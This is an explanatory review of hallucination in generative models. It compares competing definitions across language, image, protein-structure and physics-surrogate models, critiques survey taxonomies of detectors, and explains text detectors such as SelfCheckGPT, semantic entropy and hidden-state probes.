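# Hallucination in generative models: how it is detected, and why it is hard to check in physics and engineering

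## What counts as a hallucination in a generative model?

A hallucination in a generative model is an output, or part of one, that looks plausible but misrepresents its subject because of how the model generated it. A generative model learns a distribution from training examples and draws new, complex outputs from it, such as paragraphs, photographs, molecular structures or maps of the air flow around a wing. Researchers use the word for failures in all of these, but they define it differently, so some outputs count as hallucinations under one definition and not under another.

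Invented citations are the most familiar example. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 language models to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. None of the models had web search, and adding it might well lower these figures. Invented references also reach the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in four collections of papers. Projecting from data through August, they estimated that about 147,000 invented references entered those collections in 2025.

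*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gives a second example, in which an image generator trained on 5,000 images of human hands produced some hands with an extra or missing finger.

Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered, never settle into one shape. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules they bind, sometimes predicts a compact fold there anyway. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, call this hallucination and report that extra training data greatly reduced it. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, still found hallucinations when they compared predictions for 72 proteins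 with DisProt, a database of disordered proteins. They classed 22% of the residues (the amino-acid units of the chain) as hallucinated. Their count includes the reverse mistake, predicting disorder where the real chain has a fixed shape, so it overstates how often the system predicts folds that do not exist.

### How a model draws an output

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026), a philosophical study of generative models in science, traces much of hallucination to the fact that a generative model returns a whole structure with many parts, whereas a classifier picks a label from a short list. For example, there are about 10^130 possible amino-acid sequences of length 100. No training set can show which regions of a space that large correspond to real things, so a model that goes beyond its examples has to fill in regions where the data carry little information. Models also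 tend to capture local patterns better than long-range ones, so an output can be wrong as a whole even when every detail is right.

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Most such models generate text one word or word fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece and drawing one according to those probabilities. Spelling and grammar come out right because their patterns recur constantly in the training text, whereas a stranger's birthday may appear there only once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also derive a lower bound on hallucination for models that have finished only the initial training on a large body of text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once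 in that text, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Diffusion models, which now dominate image generation, work on the whole output at once. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the method as the reversal of a gradual corruption. Training takes a real example x₀ and mixes in random noise over many small steps. After t steps it has become

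x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. A neural network receives x_t and learns to predict ε. Generation then runs backwards: start from pure noise, estimate the noise, remove a little of it, and repeat, often a thousand times. Up to a scaling factor, the predicted noise gives the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. It points in the direction in which the sample becomes more probable.

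AlphaFold 3 likewise samples the coordinates of atoms, given the protein's sequence. As Abramson and colleagues point out, each answer has sharply defined local structure even where the network is uncertain about the positions. A model that averaged over its uncertainty would return a blurred structure there. A sample looks sharp whether or not the network is certain, so its sharpness is no evidence that it is correct.

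In physics and engineering, the usual tool is a solver, a program that computes a physical result from the governing equations. Solvers can be very slow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a high-resolution simulation of climate or turbulence can take hours, days or months. In the benchmark study *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (2026), a single candidate design took about 96 core hours, or four days on one processor core. Researchers therefore use surrogates, which are fast learned models trained on a solver's inputs and outputs to stand in for it.

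Not all surrogates are generative. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering models, describes some that return one number, such as a pressure loss, and others that return a whole physical field. A wrong number is just an error. "Hallucination" applies to surrogates that generate something with internal structure, because the parts can look right even when the whole is wrong. *Conditional Denoising Model as a Physical Surrogate Model* (2026) uses one such surrogate, a denoising model, in place of a plasma simulator.

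### The history of the word

In computer vision, "hallucination" originally had a positive meaning. A low-resolution photograph of a face does not contain enough information to determine the fine detail, so programs for "face hallucination", such as the one Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published in 1999, added plausible detail to make a sharper picture. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) still describes a beneficial role for hallucination in producing realistic images. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, argue that generative models work satisfactorily only with "a certain degree of fantasy" in how they sample. Good and bad hallucinations arise in much the same way, when the model fills in what the data leave open. Whether the result counts as a fault depends on what the user takes the output to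 be.

The pejorative sense became established in language research. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Critics object that the term suggests a mind with perceptions, and some prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication". Researchers who keep the term mostly accept this objection. Kalai and colleagues note that the failure differs fundamentally from human hallucination, and Rathkopf calls the comparison misleading but thinks insisting on a replacement is futile. Liu and colleagues also consider the word too entrenched to replace.

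### Text: the world or the source

Researchers working on automatic summaries extended the translation researchers' idea by counting any part of a summary that the input document didn't support as a hallucination, even if it was true. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the document, while an *extrinsic* one adds something that the document neither supports nor contradicts. Once language models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world.

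This left two standards in use. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, and factuality is agreement with the world. In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) stress that a statement can be true but unsupported by the source, or faithful to a source that is wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This answer would count as a hallucination in research on summaries but not in research on factual questions.

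They require the evaluator to specify a reference world W (a document, a database, a simulator), which part of W the model can access, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. Together, W and P determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown. An output y contains a hallucination with respect to W and P if at least one claim in C(y), the set of claims in y, is false. Under this definition, an agent that has the facts right but chooses a bad plan has made a mistake but has not hallucinated.

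The scheme is useful, and it suits physics because it allows a simulator as the reference world, but it does not fully cover the older definitions. If a summary adds a true fact that is missing from the document, that fact would be "unknown" under the scheme and so not a hallucination, whereas the summarization researchers did count it as one. To match their classification, the evaluator has to stipulate that the document is complete, so that anything it omits is false.

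An invented citation is an easy case for factuality, because the cited work either exists or does not. But a citation may also be only partly wrong. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, 7,581 references identified a real paper, but the author list was right in only about half of those they could assess. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the rest.

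Another definition for text, used in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), is that a model hallucinates if it generates a claim that its training data do not support. This suits an experiment on how privacy-protecting training affects the facts a model learns. It is odd as a general definition, because it would count a correct inference that nobody had written down as a hallucination but not a popular myth copied from the web.

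### Images: low density

For diffusion models the best-developed definition is also about data. Aithal and colleagues write q(x) for the probability density of real data at the point x, and count x as hallucinated when that density is negligible:

H_ε(q) = { x : q(x) ≤ ε },

with ε zero or vanishingly small. (They write "<", but with ε at zero that would leave the set empty. The form with "≤" is Rathkopf's restatement.) The density here belongs to real data in general and not to the finite training set. A new picture of an ordinary hand is absent from the training set and still has a respectable density.

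The definition is easiest to apply in their toy experiments. In one, every training image has three columns, and a coin toss decides whether the first holds a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no shape can appear twice. The trained model produced a few images with a repeated shape, which are clearly hallucinations because the rule gives them a probability of exactly zero. In another experiment, the data are single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. The model sometimes generated numbers in the gaps because the network learns a smoothed version of the true score.

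Hallucinations are harder to define for photographs of hands because nobody can write down the true density q. People instead judge a sixth finger by what they know of anatomy. Some people are born with six fingers on a hand, so the true density of such photographs is low but not zero, and whether a generated one counts as a hallucination depends on the threshold ε.

For the protein, the density has to be conditional on the sequence, because a compact fold is ordinary for proteins in general and wrong only for this chain.

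### Inverse problems: what the measurement justifies

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an object, such as an image, from indirect or incomplete measurements. Many arise in medical scanning. The measurement is y = A(x*) + n, where x* is the true image, A is the measuring process and n is noise. Because A discards information, many images fit the same y, and a diffusion model can fill in the missing information based on what images usually look like.

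*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinated content as content that the reconstruction procedure introduces or strongly amplifies, that appears as meaningful structure rather than random noise, and that is not faithful to the true image x* in a way the measurement justifies. The definition excludes blur, missing texture and small pixel errors, which lower image quality without adding meaningful structure.

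Some hallucinations of this sort are visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot without knowing what the true image looks like. The more worrying ones look entirely natural. In one of the paper's examples, a standard method sharpens a blurred face and adds part of a pair of glasses that the person was not wearing. Checking the result against the density of real photographs does not help detect this error, because faces with glasses are common.

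### Science: misrepresenting the phenomenon

Rathkopf defines hallucination for scientific use in terms of an output's target, the thing the output is supposed to represent. An output is a hallucination if it misrepresents its target when read in the standard way for outputs of its kind, and if the misrepresentation is not strategic and arose from the model's generative activity rather than from the training data or the inputs.

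The clause about strategy sets aside idealisations. A physicist who assumes a frictionless plane misrepresents the plane on purpose, and colleagues allow for it.

The clause about origin excludes inherited errors. A model that reproduces a mislabelled training example, or a surrogate that copies a flaw in its solver, has made an error but has not hallucinated. Origin can be hard to establish, but the citation study offers a rare test. Of its 69 passages, 50 had been published with a fabricated reference, so a model might have repeated it from its training data, but this seldom happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the generated titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, and the identifiers almost never matched. Topaz and colleagues consider this consistent with fresh generation, though it does not establish the mechanism.

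The clause about reading matters most, because the same output can misrepresent under one reading and not under another. Rathkopf's example is a website that shows computer-generated cats. All of its pictures, even the flawless ones, are misrepresentations if read as photographs of particular animals, but they are mostly fine if read as examples of what cats look like. Similarly, a generated hand with five fingers misrepresents if someone presents it as a photograph of a real person, whereas a hand with six also fails as a picture of what hands are normally like. AlphaFold's compact fold is a clearer case, because biologists read its output as the structure of the molecule, and the molecule has no such structure. The definition cannot be used to classify an output when a scientific community has not settled how to read it.

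Rathkopf objects that the density definition would discard discoveries. Scientists look for structure that the training data do not already show. A sample that falls between the known clusters may be a modelling error or something new, and a filter that removes everything improbable removes both. The objection rests on an older point from the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward, that science uses data as evidence about phenomena and that data also reflect the instruments and sampling that produced them. Conformity to data is therefore the wrong standard.

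In its simplest form, Rathkopf's objection applies to a filter that compares outputs with the training set. Aithal and colleagues sometimes describe hallucinations as samples that could never occur in the training data, but their formula refers to q, the distribution of real data, under which a genuine but unrecorded protein fold might be quite probable. Rathkopf still seems right about two kinds of case, because q is a distribution of data. A real structure that no experiment can record has no density under q, while an invented citation that several papers have since repeated has some density among real reference lists, even though it is false.

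The density definition still has much in its favour. When someone knows the true distribution, as in the experiment with shapes, it gives an exact answer and needs no expert to interpret the output. Rathkopf concedes that it is reasonable in such cases. The phenomenon-centred definition comes with no procedure for applying it. Users must already know enough about the target to recognise a misrepresentation, and at the frontier of a science they may lack that knowledge.

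The density definition can be difficult to apply even when the true distribution is known. A deterministic solver returns exactly one result for each input, so the true distribution for that input is concentrated at a single point. Taken literally, the definition would class a surrogate's output as hallucinated even if it differed from the solver's result only in the sixth decimal place. To be useful in physics, the definition needs a tolerance based on the task.

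### One output or many

A generative model can also fail without producing a single bad output, through mismodelling, which is a systematic difference between the distribution of its samples and the true distribution. Kalai and colleagues mention a language model that only repeats random documents from an error-free training set. It never outputs a falsehood, yet it has not learned the distribution of language. AlphaFold 3 has a less extreme version of the problem. Abramson and colleagues report that repeated runs with different random seeds do not approximate the range of shapes a molecule takes in solution, which would be a defect even if every predicted shape were real.

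Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million samples to see clearly the numbers that fell between their clusters. Each of those numbers is a hallucination, but they are so rare that they may barely change the average or spread of the whole set.

SEEDS, a diffusion model that Rathkopf discusses, takes a few conventional weather forecasts and generates a large ensemble from them, typically 512 complete maps of the world's weather. Each map represents one way the weather might turn out, so a map isn't wrong just because the weather turns out differently. It misrepresents the weather only if it shows a physically impossible state. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm column must be taller than a cold one to produce the same drop in pressure. A generated map could, for example, contain a temperature and a column height that are each plausible but cannot occur together.

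Forecasters use the ensemble as a whole, rather than any single map, to estimate probabilities. If 30 maps in 100 show rain, they can read that as a 30% chance of rain only after comparing such frequencies with past weather. A few physically impossible maps among 512 may do little harm to the forecast, provided they do not all err in the same direction.

The same distinction complicates the definition for inverse problems. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves open whether the person wears glasses, and three in ten of the faces that would produce the same blur have glasses. An ideal sampler would then include glasses in about three out of ten reconstructions. If the person wore none, each of those three is wrong about that person, but the ten together accurately represent the uncertainty that the photograph leaves.

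## How do surveys sort hallucinations and the methods for detecting them?

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means, and surveys of the subject reflect this. Five broad surveys from 2025 and 2026, four about language models and one about images, agree little on how to define hallucination or how to sort detectors, which are procedures that score how likely an output is to be a hallucination.

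*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts detectors by their access to the model. White-box detectors use the model's internals, such as neuron activations or the probability it gave each word, while black-box detectors use only its inputs and outputs. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) sorts detectors by the kind of evidence they use. Its five families are retrieval, uncertainty, embedding, learning and self-consistency.

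*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) mainly catalogues the errors. It also describes benchmarks and metrics for detecting them, and a separate chapter covers why readers miss them. People tend to trust fluent answers, even after a warning that the system makes mistakes. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists causes, detection methods and remedies for each stage of a model's development and use, from data collection through training to inference (when the model answers users).

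*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* covers models that describe images and models that generate them from text prompts. It distinguishes benchmarks, which measure how often a model hallucinates, from detectors, which check a particular output for hallucinations.

| Survey | Outputs covered | Kinds of hallucination | Kinds of detector | Place given to physical law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
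| Li and colleagues, July 2025 | Text | Factual, faithfulness, logical | White-box, black-box | No category |
| *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, July 2025 | Text about images, images from text | Faithfulness (object, attribute, scene); factuality (common sense, specialist knowledge) | White-box, black-box, at several levels of detail | Named under specialist knowledge, with an example from optics |
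| Cossio, August 2025 | Text, with short passages on code and image description | Intrinsic or extrinsic; factuality or faithfulness; nine further groups | Benchmarks and metrics | No category |
| Alansari and Luqman, October 2025 | Text, including code | Intrinsic or extrinsic; factual or faithful | Retrieval, uncertainty, embedding, learning, self-consistency | No category |
| Lamba and colleagues, August 2026 | Text | By cause: data, training, inference | By the same three stages | An entry in a table of prevention methods |

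### One word, several meanings

Faithfulness usually means agreement with a given source, but Li and colleagues use it to mean doing what the user asked. In their example, a user asks when Biden took office and whom he defeated, and the model gives the right date but leaves out the opponent. They count this as a faithfulness hallucination, though a milder one than an answer that addresses neither question. Alansari and Luqman likewise count a full paragraph as unfaithful when the user asked for a one-sentence summary. They also treat logical inconsistency as a kind of unfaithfulness, such as answering "50" to 5 + 5 × 5, whereas Li and colleagues put logical errors in a separate class.

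Of these three answers, only the arithmetic one states anything false. The definition by Liu and colleagues requires a false claim, so it would exclude the other two. That seems right, because an incomplete or overlong reply is a failure to do the task, and calling it a hallucination would make the word cover almost any bad answer.

Surveys also define "extrinsic" differently. Alansari and Luqman use the definition from summarization research, which counts details missing from the reference text even if they are true. Their example is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. Cossio defines extrinsic hallucinations as text that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes, such as a claim that hunters wiped out "the Parisian Tiger" in 1885. A true detail that the model learned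 in training but that is missing from the reference text would be extrinsic under the first definition but not the second. Two studies using different definitions could therefore report quite different rates of extrinsic hallucination for the same answers.

Li and colleagues also count some correct answers as hallucinations. They define a hallucination as an answer to a question q that lies outside F(q), the set of acceptable answers. But they also add "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but no item in the training data supports it. A true answer would normally belong to F(q), so this category does not fit their definition. Like the definition based on training data, the category includes correct inferences, such as a surrogate's accurate prediction for a shape absent from its training set.

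They acknowledge another problem with their formal definition. F(q) is a set of strings, so it excludes correct answers with unexpected wording. As with surrogates, the definition needs a tolerance, here a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Cossio's nine further groups overlap because they rest on different principles. Temporal errors are defined by subject, ethical violations by harm, and code errors by task. An invented court decision, for example, appears under both fabricated information and ethical violations. Cossio quotes shares for some groups, including 19% for logical errors, 12% for temporal errors and 6% for ethical violations. These figures are hard to interpret without a rule for classifying cases that fit several groups.

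### Where the same method ends up

The sorting of detectors has similar problems. Semantic entropy samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Li and colleagues classify it as a white-box method, presumably because the calculation can use the model's own word probabilities, while Alansari and Luqman classify it under uncertainty. SelfCheckGPT, which also samples several answers and checks whether they agree, is a black-box method for Li and colleagues and a self-consistency method for Alansari and Luqman. Because both methods start by asking the model the same question repeatedly, a reader who treats the headings as independent kinds of evidence would count one kind twice.

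The line between white-box and black-box detection is also unclear. Li and colleagues classify as black-box a method that analyses how much information the model's successive layers carry, even though it requires access to those layers. The division still helps users work out which detectors they can run.

Sorting by stage causes more trouble. Lamba and colleagues define detection as catching a hallucination after it occurs, yet their detection methods include removing duplicates from the training data, which happens before the model produces any output. They also list similar cleaning under prevention. The comparison of outputs with Wikipedia and other reference sources appears twice, as "grounded fact-checking" under data and as "cross-reference testing" under inference. Self-consistency is listed both as a detection method, in which disagreement among answers signals a possible hallucination,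 and as a preventive measure, in which the system returns the most common answer. Such a scheme can help a developer decide where to intervene, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished output.

A survey can also be less current than its publication date suggests. Lamba and colleagues published in August 2026, but their search covered 2020 to 2025. They started with 157 articles, of which 112 passed the first screening. They then dropped 58 because the full text was unavailable and others for less common reasons, leaving 30. They say they wanted representative examples rather than a complete catalogue.

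Comparison tables in surveys also deserve some suspicion. Li and colleagues, Alansari and Luqman, and Lamba and colleagues each include a table comparing their survey with earlier ones, and each give their own full marks (ten out of ten, eight out of eight and thirteen out of thirteen, respectively). Two of the tables also disagree about a 2024 survey by Tonmoy and colleagues. Li and colleagues credit it with covering detection, while Lamba and colleagues give it no credit for detection at any stage.

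Surveys differ even in how they describe single methods. Alansari and Luqman say that FactCC, a classifier that checks summaries against their sources, was trained on artificially altered text, whereas Cossio says it was trained on summaries that people had labelled. The difference matters because a classifier trained on artificial errors may do worse on the errors that models really make. The original papers are a safer guide to such details than the surveys.

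### What the surveys agree on

Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single kind of detector is enough, because each kind has weaknesses. Retrieval depends on the quality of the documents it finds. Trained classifiers need labelled examples and may fail on a new subject. Uncertainty and self-consistency methods fail when a model is confidently wrong, because it then gives the same false answer every time. Embedding methods, which compare numerical representations of meaning, have the same problem when they rely on the model's own representations.

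Combining detectors helps only if they fail in different ways. Adding a self-consistency check to an uncertainty score may help little, since both rely on information already in the model, whereas retrieval brings in information from outside it. The source of a detector's information is a better guide to choosing detectors than any of the surveys' headings. This applies equally to physics, where a solver or a measurement can supply the outside information.

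Alansari and Luqman also stress that performance depends on the task. Studies usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated output above a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the survey's results table, one detector based on attention patterns (which parts of the text the model weighs most heavily) scores 0.96 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, but 0.60 on summaries of news stories. Other entries in the table are accuracies or F1 scores (F1 combines missed hallucinations with false alarms), so ranking all the methods would mean little.

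Li and colleagues and Cossio both hold that hallucination is inevitable. Cossio relies on a proof by diagonalisation, which lists every language model at every stage of its training and pairs each entry with a different question. The proof then defines the "true" answer to each question as something other than the paired model's answer, so every model on the list is wrong on at least one question.

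The proof is valid but shows less than it seems to. It defines "truth" as a function built to disagree with every model on the list, and it doesn't show that anyone would ever ask about that function. It also allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator hallucinates, since one can always define a function that disagrees with it. Li and colleagues argue instead from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern systems of axioms and proofs, but they assume without showing that a language model is such a system. Neither argument establishes how often a model will be wrong on a real task. Both lead to the advice to check outputs by outside means, but a stronger reason for doing so is that internal checks fail when a model is confidently wrong.

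### How much the surveys say about physical law

None of the four surveys of language models has a category for outputs governed by physical law. Alansari and Luqman cover translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue, descriptions of tables, paraphrase and code, and single out medicine, finance and law as fields where errors have serious consequences. Physics does appear as a subject for questions. One of Cossio's examples of a factual hallucination is the statement that light travels at 100,000 km/s in a vacuum; the correct figure is about 299,792 km/s. A reader can look up that figure, but not the pressure around a wing that an engineer has just designed.

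Lamba and colleagues mention physical laws when describing DreamCoder, a system that solves problems by building short programs. They report in a table that its success rate rose from 3.7% to 79.6% on tasks that included finding physical laws. The example illustrates how built-in knowledge might prevent hallucinations in language models and does not involve checking a generated flow field.

Alansari and Luqman describe HaluAgent, a detector built on small open language models. It splits a text into sentences, verifies them with web search, a calculator or a code interpreter, and then reviews the results. When it uses the calculator, it computes the right answer instead of looking it up. Of the methods in these surveys, this is the closest to using a solver to find errors in a surrogate, though a solver is far slower.

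The image survey lists physical laws among the kinds of specialist knowledge that a generated picture can violate, alongside scientific facts and the standards of medical imaging. In its example, a model is asked to draw a laser beam passing through glass, but the picture shows no refraction and the beam reflects at the wrong angle. A viewer who knows some optics can spot both faults, and could check the reflection with a protractor if the picture showed the beam from the side.

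*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* notes that specialist errors of this kind have received relatively little attention in image generation. For synthetic medical images, researchers mostly use general scores such as FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches its caption. The survey describes both as too coarse to capture hallucinations in detail. For example, a picture with a wrongly bent beam could score well on either.

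Physicists have their own reviews of generative models, in which they write about validation and mismodelling rather than hallucination. A search for "hallucination" would therefore miss much of the relevant work, and the gap in the general surveys is partly due to this difference in vocabulary.

### The families of detector

Combining the surveys' headings and removing the overlaps leaves six families:

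- Retrieval: compare each claim with documents or a database.
- Uncertainty: look for signs that the model was guessing, such as low probabilities for the words it chose.
- Consistency: repeat or rephrase the question and see whether the answers agree.
- Internal states: read the model's activations, attention patterns or embeddings.
- Learned judges: train a classifier on labelled examples, or ask a second model for a verdict.
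- Computation: work out the answer independently, with a calculator for a sum or a solver for a physical field.

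## How are hallucinations in text detected?

Types of hallucination detector for text differ in how much access to the model they need, how much compute they use and which errors they miss.

One of the simplest signals is the probability that the model gave to each word it chose. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a language model gives "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the one the model picks may well be wrong. A low probability can therefore be a sign of guessing, but it can also mean that there are many ways to phrase the same answer. For example, the probability of a correct answer may be split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Some companies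 also withhold these probabilities from users.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Comparing several answers to the same question avoids both problems. SelfCheckGPT does this with only the model's text and the ability to query the model again. It assumes that a model will repeat well-learned facts and vary the details it makes up. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a passage about a person, then 20 more from the same prompt with a setting that made the output more random. They compared every sentence of the original with each of the 20 new passages.

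In the most accurate version, a language model receives one new passage and one original sentence, and answers Yes or No to whether the passage supports the sentence. A Yes counts as x = 0 and a No as x = 1. The sentence's score is the average over all N passages:

S = (1/N) · Σ xₙ

If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence about someone's date of birth, that sentence scores 0.75.

The original passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one against 20 extra passages took about 160 Yes-or-No questions. Manakul and colleagues call this version computationally heavy. They suggest replacing the language model with a smaller classifier trained to spot contradictions, which did nearly as well. Using fewer extra passages also reduces computation. With 4 instead of 20, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

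The version that needs the least compute counts words and treats a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that rarely appears in the other passages. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 successor, keeps this as one of several modules but counts words with very similar meanings together.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed further. The detector samples ten answers to a question and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. The detector then computes

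H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of the probability that falls in group c. If the word probabilities are available, the detector uses them to work out p_c. If not, it uses the fraction of the sampled answers in the group, which Farquhar and colleagues found to work about as well.

They mention a model that was asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, and sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that seven of ten answers name G12C, two name G12D and one names G12V. Then

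H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. If all ten answers name G12C, they form one group with p = 1, so the entropy H is 0.

But if all ten answers name G12D, H is also 0. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so a model that repeats the same falsehood gets the same score as one that repeats the truth. The score also applies to the question rather than to any particular answer, so in the 7-2-1 example, a detector might flag the question even though the most common answer is correct.

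The grouping can also be wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The detector put them in separate groups and wrongly reported a hallucination.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

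Sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as producing the answer once, according to *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026). Sorting the answers into groups adds to this, because the detector compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions. Ten answers take 18 one-way comparisons if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Their method is not meant to catch misconceptions that the model learned from its training data.

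Later work suggests this is a serious gap. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that language models are very good at "steadfastly" repeating a wrong answer. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations with low semantic entropy at the usual sampling temperature, and even more at a lower temperature, where the output is less random. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones, a difference too small to be much use. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that a related entropy signal reverses on questions about citations, so catching an invented reference calls for looking it up in an outside source.

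*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives some idea of how many errors sampling could catch. It examined nine models at the point where each settled on its answer. Depending on the model, the correct answer still had a probability of at least 20% in 16% to 47% of the hallucinated outputs. At a probability of 20%, ten samples would include the correct answer at least once about 89% of the time, so these hallucinations should usually produce disagreement between samples. Some of the others would too, if the model gives several different wrong answers.

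Rewording the question can expose further errors. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to one wording but answers another correctly. Sampling only the first wording would show perfect agreement, but comparing the two would reveal the problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls such an error a "semantic illusion" and reserves "confabulation" for questions that the model gets wrong under every wording, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. Rewording doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

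*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several sampling scores, all computed from the same 20 answers. The method first collects scores for questions that the model answers correctly. For a new question, each score gets a p-value, roughly the share of those earlier questions that scored at least as high. The detector raises an alarm when the p-values are low enough, with thresholds that keep the rate of false alarms below a chosen level. This is useful when false alarms cause serious problems, but all the scores can miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

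### Probes on hidden states

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or word fragment) as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and estimates whether the text is hallucinated. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

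Here h is the hidden state, p is the estimated probability of a hallucination, and training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, an early probe of this kind that replaces the single weighted sum with a small neural network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. To train it, Azaria and Mitchell built a set of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. They took most of the true statements from tables and made false ones by swapping in values from other rows. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about one subject. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

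A model may write a false sentence even if its activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell attribute this to the model writing one token at a time and being unable to take a token back. In one of their examples, a sentence places the town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of Niger". Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. Many African countries' names begin with "the republic of", so those words were a likely continuation, but after them the sentence could no longer end correctly.

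Researchers choose where to read the hidden state partly by trial and error. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two 32-layer models, and in one model the 20th layer gave the best results. They reasoned that early layers mostly capture low-level features of the input and that the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, also found that the best layer usually lies between the middle and the end of the model. Researchers must also choose a position in the text. A probe can read the state near the end of a finished answer or just before the model begins to answer. The earlier reading would let a system avoid generating a doubtful answer.

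*LUMOS* (2026) still uses SAPLMA, applying it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the one that looks most truthful. In a newer probe, Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few vectors into the input and train them to make the hidden states easier to classify. This improved on an ordinary probe in most of their tests, but training took 85 minutes on a GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models) for a mid-sized model, and 27 hours in a more demanding case.

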